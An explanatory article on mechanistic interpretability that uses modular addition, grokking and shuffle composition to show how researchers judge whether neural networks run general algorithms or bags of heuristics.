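# Telling heuristics from algorithms in neural networks, with and without a known correct algorithm

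## What separates an algorithm from a heuristic inside a neural network?

A neural network is a computer program whose behaviour comes from a large set of adjustable numbers rather than instructions written by a programmer. Training changes those numbers a little at a time, over many examples, until the program's outputs are good. The trained network may add, translate or write code very well without anyone knowing how. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to recover the method from the numbers. Sometimes they conclude that a network runs an algorithm, much like the addition procedure that children learn at school, and sometimes that it relies on a collection of heuristics, or rules of thumb. Researchers often can't tell the two apart from a test score, but the difference matters because rules of thumb that worked well on the training examples can fail on a slightly unusual one.

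The adjustable numbers in a neural network are its weights. The network combines an input with these weights in a series of steps, or layers, and the intermediate values are its activations. After training, the weights stay fixed while the activations change with each input. A neuron is a small unit within a layer that takes a weighted sum of its inputs, applies a simple nonlinear function and outputs a single number. Most language models are transformers, whose layers each have neurons and also attention heads, which carry information from one position in the text to another. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a transformer's computation as a running sum. Each group of attention heads and each group of neurons adds its output to the total, and the model turns the final total into scores, or logits, for every token (a word,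 a piece of a word or a number) that could come next. If the prompt is "47 + 38 =" and 85 is a single token, the model answers correctly when 85 gets the highest logit.

### The function, the algorithm and the implementation

Adding two whole numbers from 0 to 99 is a task small enough to analyze completely. There are 10,000 possible pairs, each with one right answer between 0 and 198. Even here, the claim that a network "does addition" can mean several things. The usual way of separating these meanings comes from the study of vision. Marr (1982), in the book *Vision*, argued that anyone who wants to understand an information-processing device has to study it at three levels, and explained them using a supermarket cash register.

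Marr's computational level describes what a device computes and why. The cash register computes addition, which maps 47 and 38 to 85 however the numbers are written. It computes addition because of what customers expect when they shop. Buying nothing should cost nothing, the total should not depend on the order of the goods or on whether customers pay for them in two piles, and returning an item for a refund should leave customers where they started. Marr pointed out that these expectations mathematically define addition, so a register that computed anything else would be computing the wrong thing.

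The algorithmic level describes how the device represents the numbers and which steps it performs on them to get from input to output. Many algorithms can compute the same function, and the representation affects which of them are practical. Column addition, for example, is easier with Arabic numerals than with Roman ones. The implementation level describes the machinery that carries out the algorithm. A child who adds from right to left, carrying a digit when necessary, may follow the same algorithm as the wires and transistors of the register.

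A neural network's machinery consists of weights and activations. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (Ku, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) applies Marr's levels to language models and places artificial neurons, and the techniques for examining them, at the implementation level. Whether a network adds by algorithm or by heuristic is a question about the algorithmic level. Researchers therefore measure at the implementation level and draw conclusions about the algorithmic level. Marr advised extreme caution about this step when the evidence came from recordings of nerve cells.

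The boundaries between levels are not always sharp. In *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) give the example of stochastic gradient descent, a training method. Adam is a more specific version of it, and Adam with a stated learning rate is more specific still. They deliberately leave the notion of an algorithm open-ended. Confusing the levels can also produce disagreements with little substance. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) attributes to such confusion much of the dispute over whether different networks learn the same method for modular addition (addition that wraps around, like the hours on a clock).

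### Three ways to add two numbers

The crudest way to add two numbers from 0 to 99 is to store all 10,000 sums in a *lookup table*, a list of inputs with their answers. Each entry answers only one problem, so the entry for 47 + 38 doesn't help with 47 + 39. A network that only stored the 3,000 sums it saw in training would have no basis for answering the remaining 7,000.

Column addition needs far less storage than a complete table of answers. You add the units digits, write down the last digit of the result, and carry 1 if the result is 10 or more. Then you add the tens digits and the carry. For 47 + 38, the units give 15, so you write 5 and carry 1. The tens give 4 + 3 + 1 = 8, so the answer is 85. Logicians would call this an effective method. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Church-Turing Thesis* (1997) defines one as a finite number of exact instructions that produce the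 desired result in a finite number of steps, with no insight or ingenuity from whoever carries them out. A *general algorithm* is a procedure whose steps give the right answer across the whole domain of a task, not only on the cases seen in training. Column addition needs the 100 sums of single digits and the rule for carrying. The same instructions work for numbers up to 999, where a complete table would need a million entries.

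A *heuristic* is a rule that responds to a limited pattern in the input and favours answers that are often, but not always, right. Some heuristics only narrow the range of possible answers: "two odd numbers give an even sum" is always true, but for two odd numbers below 100 it leaves 99 possible answers, 98 of them wrong. Others give a single answer that is sometimes wrong. Someone who does column addition but always forgets the carry will get 75 for 47 + 38, but will be right whenever the units digits add up to 9 or less, which happens in 5,500 of the 10,000 pairs of whole numbers from 0 to 99.

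Several heuristics can together pick out an answer that none of them could alone. In the earlier example, 47 + 38, one rule favours answers from 70 to 88, because the first number is in the forties and the second in the thirties. Another favours answers that end in 5, because the last digits are 7 and 8. Only 75 and 85 satisfy both. A third rule, that a number in the high forties and one in the high thirties add up to at least 80, leaves only 85. A network uses a *bag of heuristics* if it has many such rules, each raising the logits of the answers it favours, and outputs the answer with the highest total.

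The boundaries between these definitions aren't sharp. The complete lookup table is right on all 10,000 pairs, so accuracy within the domain isn't enough to make something an algorithm in the interesting sense. Column addition itself contains a small lookup table for single digits. And a bag of heuristics with a last-digit rule for every pair of digits, plus exact rules for when to carry, would be equivalent to column addition.

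In practice, the errors are often the best clue. Marr observed that different algorithms tend to fail in very different ways when pushed to their limits. When the numbers extend to 999, the person who forgets the carry drops from 55% correct to about 30%, while column addition stays at 100%. Ku and colleagues report that GPT-4, a language model from 2023, counted the letters in a list correctly 97% of the time when the answer was 30 but 17% of the time when it was 29. This is presumably because 30 is more common in text, which would not affect a procedure that actually counted.

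Sasaki, Kamoda and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics*, looked for a similar signature in seven language models that had to pick the larger of two quantities, such as 110 cm and 1.2 m. The exact method is to convert both to one unit. They define heuristics as cues that predict the model's answer without fully implementing the correct comparison rule, such as which numeral is larger and which unit is larger. In this example, 110 cm has the larger numeral and 1.2 m has the larger unit. The models went wrong in close comparisons, where such cues cancel out. For one model comparing metric lengths, the true difference between the quantities explained 69% of the variation in how strongly the model preferred one answer, while the two cues explained 82%. Among the closest comparisons, the figures were 2% and 76%. Some of that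 gap comes from selecting close comparisons, since the true difference hardly varies among them, but the selection less easily explains why the cues still predict the model's preference so well.

### Looking inside the network

Behaviour alone can't always show which mechanism a network uses, though. *Same behavior, different mechanism* (2026) describes a network with feedback loops and a chain without any that give the same outputs for the same inputs at the moment of response. On a measure of how integrated a system is, the looped network scores 0.28 bits and the chain scores zero. Trials that only set the input and read the output at that moment can't tell them apart, however many are run.

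Examining a network's internals does not immediately settle whether it uses an algorithm or a heuristic either. Researchers can always record all the arithmetic the network performs on a given input, and *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) treats this record as a formal proof that the network gives that output for that input. But the record is usually a poor explanation because it is long and gives little insight. Researchers therefore use several methods to look for a *circuit*, a smaller set of the network's parts and the connections between them that carries out a given task.

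A *probe* is a small separate model that a researcher trains to predict some property from a network's activations. For addition, a probe might learn to predict from a middle layer whether the units digits produce a carry. If it succeeds, the activations contain that information, but the network may not use it. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models Part II* (Millière and Buckner, 2024) compares this to throwing block letters that spell a word into a pond. A good enough instrument might recover the word from the ripples, but we wouldn't conclude that the pond represents the word.

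Researchers have to interfere with a network to find out what it uses. In an *ablation*, they remove a part, or fix its output at zero or at its average over many inputs, and see what gets worse. Using zero is simpler but can put the network in a state that never arises in normal use. Whichever method they use, the damage can be hard to interpret because a network may spread one concept over many neurons and use one neuron for several concepts.

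*Activation patching* is a more precise test. An experimenter first runs the network on 47 + 38 and stores its activations, then runs it on 41 + 38, which involves no carry and gives 79. The experimenter then runs 41 + 38 again, but replaces one component's activation with its value from 47 + 38. If that component holds the carry of column addition, the output should change to 89, because the units digit stays the same and the tens digit increases by one. That answer is wrong for both sums, and it would be difficult to explain unless something in the network worked like a carry. Geiger and colleagues note that activation patching is also called interchange intervention and resampling ablation.

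Once there is a candidate circuit, the usual check is to ablate everything outside it and see how much of the performance survives. Researchers call the result *faithfulness*:

faithfulness = (circuit score − fully ablated score) / (full score − fully ablated score)

The score can be any measure of performance, often the logit of the right answer minus the logit of a wrong one. If the whole network scores 10, the circuit alone scores 9, and the network with every part ablated scores 2, then faithfulness is (9 − 2)/(10 − 2), or 0.875. Arora and colleagues add a reverse test, completeness, in which they ablate the circuit and keep the rest. A perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1 and a completeness of 0. In the language model Llama 3.1 8B, about 200 neurons came close to both values on matching verbs to subjects ("the parents are", "the parent is").

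A circuit's faithfulness score can exceed 1, so it isn't a true percentage. *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models* (2024) reports 0.20 for one circuit and 3.48 for another, whose logit difference was more than three times that of the full model. A circuit can outperform the full network by leaving out components that work against the right answer. The baseline also varies. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (2024) uses the network's performance on corrupted inputs instead of a fully ablated score. When *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) re-examined a well-known circuit, the score depended on details such as whether the ablation removed components or the connections between them. A faithfulness score therefore means little without an account of how it was calculated.

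A more basic limitation is that faithfulness shows whether a researcher has found the right parts of the network, but not what method those parts carry out. A circuit that holds a lookup table can have a faithfulness of 1, and so can a circuit that always omits the carry, if the whole network omits it too. More than one account of the method may fit. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) describes a tiny network, with two inner layers of three neurons each, that computes XOR (the output is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1). A search for just two candidate algorithms found perfect implementations of both.

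### A heuristic for what?

Forgetting the carry is an exact, finite procedure that computes some function without error. It counts as a heuristic only because the task was addition, where it gets 4,500 pairs wrong. The research also relies on comparing a network's procedure with a correct one. Sasaki and colleagues could say that certain cues fall short of the correct comparison rule because they had the rule. Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, could compare language models' arithmetic with the vertical addition that children learn.

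Calling a procedure a heuristic implies a standard to judge it against. For the cash register, that standard came from shoppers' expectations, which only one operation satisfies. Many tasks people give a language model have no such expectations to define them. There is no single right way to finish a half-written letter, for example, so no procedure can guarantee the right answer. Every procedure would then count as a heuristic, and the word would no longer distinguish anything. A researcher who wants to use the word for such tasks needs another source for the standard.

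## How was a correct algorithm recognised in networks trained on modular addition?

Addition modulo p is ordinary addition that starts again from zero whenever it reaches p. With p = 7, the numbers run from 0 to 6, and 5 + 4 gives 2 because 9 is 2 more than 7. Unlike finishing a half-written letter, this task has a clear standard of correctness, because every pair of numbers has one right answer. The answers fit in a table with p rows and p columns, and we can prove whether a proposed method works for every entry.

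Much of the later research builds on *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023), in which Nanda, Chan and colleagues trained small transformers to add modulo 113 and analysed one in detail. That model had one layer, four attention heads and 512 neurons. Its input was a, b and an equals sign, and at the equals sign it produced 113 logits, one for each possible answer. They trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs and kept the rest for testing. By the end it answered nearly all the unseen pairs correctly, so it couldn't simply have stored the training answers.

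Nanda discovered the network's method by studying the trained weights. The method is an unusual way to add, but once the researchers had written it down as a formula, they could prove with school trigonometry that it gives the right answer for every pair of inputs. They could also compare the network with the formula part by part.

### Addition as rotation

On a dial with seven evenly spaced marks, numbered 0 to 6, you can add 5 and 4 by turning the hand five marks from 0 and then four more. The hand passes 0 once and stops at 2. The network uses a version of this method with several dials at once.

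Each number a first becomes an angle, wa, where

w = 2πk/p

and k is a whole number, the frequency. With k = 1, each step from one number to the next turns the hand by one mark. With k = 2, each step turns it by two marks, so counting from 0 to p takes the hand round twice. The network represents the angle by two values, cos wa and sin wa, which give the horizontal and vertical position of the hand. This step takes almost no calculation. A transformer has a separate list of values, or embedding, for each token it can read, and training can put the right sines and cosines into each list. So the method starts with a small lookup table, as column addition does.

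The second step adds the two angles, using two standard identities:

cos w(a + b) = cos wa · cos wb − sin wa · sin wb

sin w(a + b) = sin wa · cos wb + cos wa · sin wb

This is the difficult part for a transformer, because it has to multiply values that depend on a by values that depend on b, and most of its operations are weighted sums. The attention heads and neurons do the multiplying.

The third step compares the result with every possible answer c:

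cos w(a + b − c) = cos w(a + b) · cos wc + sin w(a + b) · sin wc

For each c, cos wc and sin wc are fixed numbers that the output weights can hold, so this step is another weighted sum. A cosine reaches its maximum of 1 when the angle is zero or a whole number of turns. If p is prime, as 7 and 113 are, that happens only when c is the right answer.

For 5 + 4 modulo 7 with k = 1, each step is 51.4 degrees. The cosine and sine are −0.223 and −0.975 for 5, and −0.901 and −0.434 for 4. The identities give a cosine of 0.200 − 0.423 = −0.223 and a sine of 0.878 + 0.097 = 0.975. These are the values for 2, whose angle is 102.9 degrees. The table shows each possible answer's score, first with one frequency and then with the scores from further frequencies added.

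| Answer c | k = 1 | k = 1 and 2 | k = 1, 2 and 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.22 | −1.12 | −0.50 |
| 1 | 0.62 | 0.40 | −0.50 |
| **2** | **1.00** | **2.00** | **3.00** |
| 3 | 0.62 | 0.40 | −0.50 |
| 4 | −0.22 | −1.12 | −0.50 |
| 5 | −0.90 | −0.28 | −0.50 |
| 6 | −0.90 | −0.28 | −0.50 |

A single frequency gives 2 the highest score, but 1 and 3 score not much lower. Adding frequencies widens the gap, because they all peak at the right answer but give different scores to the wrong ones. The extra frequencies matter more when there are 113 possible answers. At frequency 14, an answer that is off by 8 scores 0.998, almost as much as the right one. At frequency 35 the same answer scores −0.990, so its two scores nearly cancel when added. The network that Nanda and colleagues studied used five frequencies out of a possible 56.

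### Comparing the network with the formula

The first clue came from a Fourier transform, which breaks a list of values into waves of different frequencies. Across the 113 inputs, the embeddings had noticeable strength at only six frequencies, and the later parts of the network used five of these: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. The attention patterns and neuron activations also rose and fell in regular waves as a and b changed. Nanda and colleagues treated this evidence as only suggestive. The waves are hard to explain if the network just stores answers, but more than one method could produce them.

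If the formula is right, the weights from the neurons to the logits should only multiply by cos wc and sin wc, which takes two directions for each of the five frequencies, or ten in total. These weights form a 113 by 512 matrix, which could have needed up to 113 independent directions. The ten predicted directions reproduced the matrix with a remainder of less than 0.55% of its size, so its rank is approximately 10.

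The formula also predicts that the neurons' combined activity along each of the ten directions should be a multiple of cos w(a + b) or sin w(a + b). A single such term explained between 93.2% and 98.2% of the variation, depending on the direction. This is stronger evidence than a trained probe would give, because the directions came from the network's own output weights, so activity along them affects the answer.

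Most individual neurons also fitted the algorithm. For 433 of the 512, the sines and cosines of a single frequency, and their products, explained more than 85% of the variation in activation. Each of these neurons fed only into the output directions for its own frequency. The network therefore appears to run five computations in parallel, one per frequency, with most neurons contributing to only one.

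Finally, the researchers tested the formula by changing the network's activations and measuring the loss, the quantity that training reduces. The loss is low when the network gives the right answers with high confidence. When they replaced the activations of the 433 neurons with values calculated from the fitted formulas, the loss rose by 3% from a very small value and accuracy didn't change. When they kept only the parts of the neurons' activity that matched cos w(a + b) and sin w(a + b), the loss fell by 77%. When they instead removed the ten output directions, the loss rose from 0.00000024 to 5.27, which is higher than the loss from giving all 113 answers the same probability.

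A researcher can ablate part of any network without knowing what it does, but replacing that part requires a written-down method for calculating what it should output for every input. The fall in loss suggests that whatever the formula leaves out was slightly harming performance, as in the circuits with a faithfulness above 1.

Nanda and colleagues wrote that they had fully reverse engineered the algorithm. Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) objected in *Modular addition without black-boxes* that the neurons remained a black box. Each neuron passes on its input if it is positive and outputs zero otherwise. The earlier work had described the neurons' inputs and outputs, but not how such simple units produce the products the algorithm requires.

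Yip and colleagues explained this step for a closely related transformer that adds modulo 59 by a slightly different correct method. Each neuron responds to a cosine wave with its own offset, or phase, and the phases are spread almost evenly around the circle. Adding up the neurons' outputs therefore approximates an integral, the area under a curve, using one thin rectangle per neuron. The exact integral is proportional to cos w(a + b − c), the score the network needs. They found that the explanation also held for 150 other transformers. Because they knew which integral the neurons were approximating, they could also bound the layer's error without running it on every pair of inputs.

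### How far the finding extends

A single network could be an exception, so Nanda and colleagues trained four more from different random starting weights. All four used the same method, each with a different set of three or four frequencies. They also varied the modulus, the number of layers and the amount of training data. They concluded that every network that generalized correctly used some version of the method, provided it was trained with weight decay, which keeps shrinking the weights during training. However, the versions varied a fair amount. The sum of cosines explained 99% of the variation in one network's logits but only 64% in another's, even though both networks answered more than 99.95% of the unseen pairs correctly.

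Rangamani (2025), in *Low Rank and Sparse Fourier Structure in Recurrent Networks*, ran similar checks on a recurrent network, which reads one token at a time and updates an internal state instead of using attention heads. The task was again addition modulo 113, with 30% of the pairs used for training. The network used six frequencies, and its output weights needed twelve directions, two per frequency, as the formula predicts. Its final state matched the predicted sines and cosines of a + b with errors below 2%.

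Rangamani also removed the frequencies from the output weights. With any one removed, the network still got at least 99.4% of its answers right. Accuracy fell to 87.3% with three removed, 28.3% with four and 0.885%, which is pure chance, with all six. Someone running an ordinary ablation study, removing one part at a time, might have concluded that none of these parts mattered much. The formula explains why losing one frequency seldom changes which answer comes first. Each frequency alone peaks at the right answer, and the others only widen the gap between it and the wrong answers. Rangamani chose the task because researchers have a good idea of what a good solution should look like.

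*A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) reports that image-generating models which learned modular addition from pictures also combine periodic features through the same trigonometric identities.

### Finding the algorithm before the test score does

In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) reported that networks trained on small tasks like modular addition can go from chance to perfect performance on unseen examples long after overfitting the training examples, which they called *grokking*. The transformer that Nanda and colleagues studied followed this pattern, soon answering all its training pairs correctly but doing badly on unseen ones until around epoch 10,000 (an epoch is one pass through the training data). Judged by test scores alone, the transformer seems to discover the algorithm abruptly.

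Knowing the algorithm let the researchers look for it earlier in training. They took the five frequencies from the finished network and went back to its earlier states with two measures:

- The *restricted loss* keeps only the parts of the logits that the formula uses at those five frequencies. It is low if the general mechanism can do the task alone.
- The *excluded loss* removes the five frequencies and keeps everything else, and the researchers measured it on the training pairs. It is low if the network gets those pairs right from memory, because memorized answers are spread over many frequencies and barely suffer from losing five.

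Up to epoch 1,400, the excluded loss fell along with the ordinary training loss while the restricted loss stayed high, so the network was memorizing. Between epochs 1,400 and 9,400, the ordinary losses on training and unseen pairs hardly changed, but the excluded loss rose and the restricted loss began to fall, so the network was increasingly using rotation even for pairs it had already memorized. The loss on unseen pairs dropped suddenly only between epochs 9,400 and 14,000, as weight decay removed the memorized answers.

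At epoch 9,000, this network behaved like a lookup table, but the general mechanism was already largely in place. Poor performance on unseen examples therefore doesn't rule out a general algorithm, since another mechanism may be outweighing its effect on the output.

Both measures depend on frequencies that the researchers identified after training had finished. Nanda and colleagues acknowledged that the measures are specific to this task and can't predict when the sudden improvement will come. The delay also depends on the training conditions. Their one-layer transformers generalized immediately when trained on 60% or more of the pairs, and didn't generalize at all without weight decay or similar regularization.

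The two mechanisms can also both remain at the end of training. In *Probability-Signature Dynamics*, Wang, Yao and colleagues (2026) gave random labels to 10% of a small network's training pairs. No rule for addition could reproduce those labels, so the network had to memorize them to get them right. With light weight decay, it scored almost 100% on the correctly labelled pairs, the randomly labelled pairs and the unseen pairs. With five times as much weight decay, it still added correctly but no longer reproduced the random labels. With no weight decay, it learned every training label, including the random ones, but scored zero on unseen pairs. The network trained with light weight decay had both an algorithm and a lookup table, so it can be a mistake to ask which of the two a network has.

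### A two-layer network from start to finish

These results left open how training finds the frequencies and how hundreds of imperfect neurons produce an exact answer. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) addressed both questions in a simpler network, which added modulo 23. It had no attention, only two layers of weights with 512 neurons between them. After training, each neuron used essentially one frequency in both its input and output weights. Together the neurons covered all 11 possible frequencies, and the phases of the neurons sharing a frequency were spread evenly around the circle.

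He and colleagues replaced the neurons' usual nonlinear function with squaring in their proofs. This makes it easier to see where the multiplication comes from, because (u + v)² contains the product 2uv. To check that the replacement was reasonable, they swapped the function in an already trained network. Accuracy stayed at 100% with squaring, the fourth power or the absolute value, but fell to about 4%, roughly chance for 23 answers, with x or x³, which can't supply the right kind of product.

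With squaring, the contribution of one neuron to the score of answer c is proportional to

cos²(w(a − b)/2) · [cos w(a + b − c) + 2 cos(wc + 2φ) + cos(w(a + b + c) + 4φ)]

where φ is the neuron's phase. The first term in the square brackets is the useful one, and it is the same for every neuron with that frequency. The other two are errors that vary with the phase. One neuron alone may favour a wrong answer, but when the phases are evenly spread, the errors add up to zero. He and colleagues call this majority voting.

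The network's method sounds very much like a bag of heuristics, and the way it combines its parts doesn't distinguish heuristics from a correct algorithm. Here, a proof that the errors cancel for every pair of numbers distinguishes them. He and colleagues could attempt such a proof only because they could write down both the right answer and each neuron's contribution.

The cancellation is incomplete because the factor cos²(w(a − b)/2) remains. Summed over all frequencies, this factor adds two smaller false peaks, at 2a and 2b modulo p. Up to a common scale, an answer's score is −1, plus p/2 if it is the right answer, plus p/4 if it equals 2a, plus p/4 if it equals 2b. For 5 + 4 modulo 7, the right answer, 2, scores 2.5. The false peaks, at 3 (5 + 5) and 1 (4 + 4), each score 0.75, and the other four answers score −1. The right answer always scores highest, and larger weights increase its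 margin. The proof assumes perfectly balanced frequencies and phases, which a real network with many neurons only approximates.

The formula for the transformer doesn't contain this extra factor, so the two networks use related but not identical methods. They also differ in how many frequencies they need. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* notes the same contrast in earlier work, where simple networks without attention used every frequency and one-layer transformers used far fewer. Including every frequency helps the simple network make better use of its neurons. With 128 neurons and a fixed scale of weights, He and colleagues measured an average loss of 1.64 for one frequency, 0.029 for four and practically zero for all 11.

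The frequency a neuron ends up with depends largely on its random starting weights, which contain a little of every frequency. If these weights are small enough, the frequencies grow independently, and a frequency grows faster if it is already strong and if its phases in the input and output weights match well. The frequency with the best initial combination of strength and phase match comes to dominate the neuron. This would explain why the frequencies in the transformers changed with the starting weights, though He and colleagues proved it only for the simpler network.

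They also trained this network on 75% of the pairs to produce grokking, and divided the process into three stages. In the first, the network memorized the training pairs and also got about 70% of the unseen ones right. It adds the embeddings of its two inputs, so it can't distinguish 5 + 4 from 4 + 5, and it was right only when it had seen the same pair in the other order. It failed completely on all other unseen pairs, so it had not partly learned addition. In the second stage, training kept lowering the loss while weight decay removed the weaker frequencies from each neuron, and the test loss fell sharply. In the third, which began around step 10,000, weight decay was the main force left and accuracy rose slowly towards 100%.

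In the two-layer network, a noisy version of the frequency pattern was already visible when memorization ended, whereas according to the earlier account, the transformer didn't use its final frequencies at all while it was memorizing. The two findings don't necessarily conflict, because the transformer was trained on 30% of the pairs and the two-layer network on 75%.

### Choosing what to look for

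He and colleagues described the weights as waves from the start. Wang and colleagues pointed out that this presupposes that waves are relevant to modular addition, which researchers knew only from earlier trained networks. Their own analysis starts with the training data. For a fixed a, the answer to each b is b shifted by a places around the dial. Shifts of every size share one set of basic patterns, which are the waves, and a shift only multiplies each pattern by a constant. So researchers can predict from the task's data what kind of structure to look for before they train a network.

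In *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) extended the two-layer analysis from modular addition to all finite groups, a large family of operations that also includes combining two shuffles of a deck of cards. They proved the majority-voting result for the operations in which order doesn't matter.

Researchers can miss the structure in a network by looking for the wrong kind, as happened with multiplication modulo 113. Earlier studies had found that networks trained on this task use all frequencies, with no small set standing out as it does in addition. In *The Discrete-Log Clock*, Nguyen (2026) trained a transformer with the same design as the one Nanda and colleagues had studied. The same analysis again found no key frequencies, and none of the 512 neurons had more than 85% of its strength at a single frequency.

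Nguyen then renumbered the inputs by writing each one as a power of 3 and using its exponent. This works because every number from 1 to 112 is a power of 3 modulo 113, and multiplying two powers of 3 means adding their exponents. For example, modulo 7, 2 is 3² and 6 is 3³, so their product is 3⁵, which is 5. Multiplying them directly gives 12, which is also 5 modulo 7. With the inputs ordered by exponent instead of by size, the transformer had four clear frequencies and 496 of its 512 neurons passed the 85% threshold, so it was adding the exponents by rotation.

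Both analyses examined the same weights. Someone who knew only the first could reasonably have concluded that the network had no tidy algorithm, perhaps just many overlapping rules. Nguyen was able to correct that conclusion by using the mathematics of multiplication to find a better way to arrange the numbers. A failed search for an algorithm is therefore weak evidence that a network relies on heuristics, unless the researcher has good reason to think the search would have recognized one.

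## What if a network solves the task correctly by a different method?

Most tasks have many correct algorithms, so even a researcher who searches in the right way may be looking for one the network doesn't use. For example, you can add 47 and 38 in columns, or you can start at 47 and count up 38 times. Both methods always work, but the second has no step that adds the tens digits, so a search for that step would fail. A mismatch with one correct algorithm therefore doesn't show that a network relies on heuristics. Researchers have already found several such mismatches in networks that do modular addition correctly.

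### Adding by midpoints

*The Clock and the Pizza* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2023) compares two transformer designs trained to add modulo 59. One was an ordinary one-layer transformer, which appeared to use the rotation method, or *clock*. The other had fixed attention, so it mixed information from the two numbers in the same way for every pair. Zhong and colleagues thought the clock relied on attention to multiply values, so the second network needed another method, which they called the *pizza*.

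Both methods begin by placing the numbers around a circle. The clock method then adds the two angles, while the pizza method takes the point halfway between the two numbers. On a dial with seven marks, the midpoint of 5 and 4 lies at 231 degrees, close to the rim, and the midpoint of 0 and 2 lies at 51 degrees, closer to the centre. Both sums equal 2 modulo 7, and the two midpoints lie in opposite directions on the same line through the centre. Every pair with the same sum modulo 7 falls on the same line, and each answer has its own line. Assigning every point on the dial to its nearest line gives 14 slices, two opposite ones for each answer. The network only has to determine which slice the midpoint is in.

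The midpoint lies at half the angle that the clock computes, or in the opposite direction. The network can double the angle without multiplying, because |cos t| − |sin t| is close to cos 2t. The absolute values also give the same result for opposite directions. Two neurons are enough to compute the absolute value of x, one that outputs x when x is positive and one that outputs −x when x is negative.

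| | Clock | Pizza |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | numbers on circles | numbers on circles |
| Intermediate value | a point on the rim at angle w(a + b) | the midpoint of a and b |
| Score of answer c | cos w(a + b − c) | \|cos(w(a − b)/2)\| · cos w(a + b − c) |

The extra factor in the pizza's score is the midpoint's distance from the centre of a circle of radius 1. The two-layer network in the previous section had the square of this factor. The factor makes the pizza weak on numbers nearly opposite each other. For 5 and 4 the distance is 0.90, but for 6 and 3 it is only 0.22. On a 12-hour dial, the midpoints of 1 and 7 and of 2 and 8 are both at the centre, though the sums are different. Using several frequencies helps, because numbers far apart on one circle may be close on another. At frequency 2, the distance for 6 and 3 rises to 0.90.

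When Zhong and colleagues kept only one circle of the fixed-attention network, the pizza formula explained about 99% of the variation in its logits and the clock formula about 75%. The network got 32.8% of all sums right with one circle and 91.4% with three. The complete network got every sum right, but someone who studied only one circle would have found a rule that fails on a predictable set of inputs, which sounds like a heuristic.

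Zhong and colleagues also trained networks with attention partway between fixed and ordinary. As attention became more flexible, the networks switched from the pizza to the clock, and those near the switch may have used the clock on some circles and the pizza on others. There are also other methods. Only 34% of the one-layer transformers arranged the numbers in clean circles. Others reached perfect accuracy with numbers arranged along lines or more complicated curves, and Zhong and colleagues did not explain how these networks solved the task.

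### Two accounts of combining shuffles

The same problem arose with shuffles. Five cards can be shuffled in 120 ways, and doing two shuffles in a row always has the same effect as a single shuffle. The network receives two shuffles and has to identify that single equivalent. The order matters, unlike in addition. In *Grokking as a Subspace Search* (2026), the network trains on 40% of the 14,400 possible pairs, which leaves 8,640 for testing. The test pairs are new combinations of shuffles the network saw in training, so it has to learn how shuffles combine.

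Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, proposed a single method for this task, modular addition and every other finite group. It uses a *representation*, which assigns each shuffle a matrix (a square grid of numbers) in such a way that multiplying two matrices gives the matrix of the combined shuffle. The method has three steps:

1. Look up the matrices for the two inputs.
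2. Multiply them.
3. For each possible answer, multiply the result by the matrix that undoes that answer, and add up the numbers on the diagonal.

If the candidate answer c is correct, the matrices in the last step multiply to the identity matrix, which has the largest possible trace (the sum of the diagonal entries). The clock is a special case of this method, because in modular addition the matrices are 2 × 2 rotation matrices, made of sines and cosines, and the trace is 2 cos w(a + b − c).

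Chughtai and colleagues found that two representations explained 84.8% of the variation in their main network's logits. Using only that part of the logits reduced the loss by 70%. They found the same method in other networks and groups, though the particular representations varied between training runs.

In *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023) trained networks in the same way but found instead that the neurons kept track of *cosets*, which are equal-sized sets whose members share a property. For the numbers modulo 6, grouping by the remainder after dividing by 3 gives the cosets {0, 3}, {1, 4} and {2, 5}, and grouping by even or odd gives {0, 2, 4} and {1, 3, 5}. You can add 5 and 4 modulo 6 using cosets alone. Their remainders after dividing by 3 are 2 and 1, which add up to 3, or 0 after wrapping around, so the answer is in {0, 3}. An odd number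 plus an even one is odd, so the answer is also in {1, 3, 5}, and must be 3 because no other number is in both sets.

For shuffles, one useful coset contains every shuffle that moves the card in place 1 to place 5. The combined shuffle belongs to it exactly when two places match, the one where the first shuffle puts that card and the one from which the second shuffle fills place 5. In an example from Stander and colleagues, a neuron assigns the five places the values 4, 2, 0, −2 and −4 and subtracts one place's value from the other's, so the result is zero only if the places match. If the result isn't zero, the network lowers the scores of all answers that put the card in place 5. Checks for all 25 combinations of starting and final place together rule out every answer but the right one.

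This account also led to the unusual prediction that replacing the neurons' function with the absolute value would make matches easier to distinguish from mismatches. A neuron normally outputs zero for any negative total, so its output is the same for some mismatches as for a match. When Stander and colleagues made this change in 128 trained networks, accuracy stayed perfect and the loss fell from 0.000002 to less than a millionth of that. They found no sign that the networks multiplied matrices, except for the simplest representation, which marks each shuffle as even or odd with a single number, +1 or −1.

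The same kind of network can provide good evidence for two different methods because both can produce almost identical logits. The larger of the two representations in Chughtai and colleagues' network scores an answer by how many cards it puts in the same place as the correct shuffle, minus one. Counting the cosets that the two shuffles share gives the same number of matching cards, so a network can produce nearly the same logits without ever multiplying a matrix.

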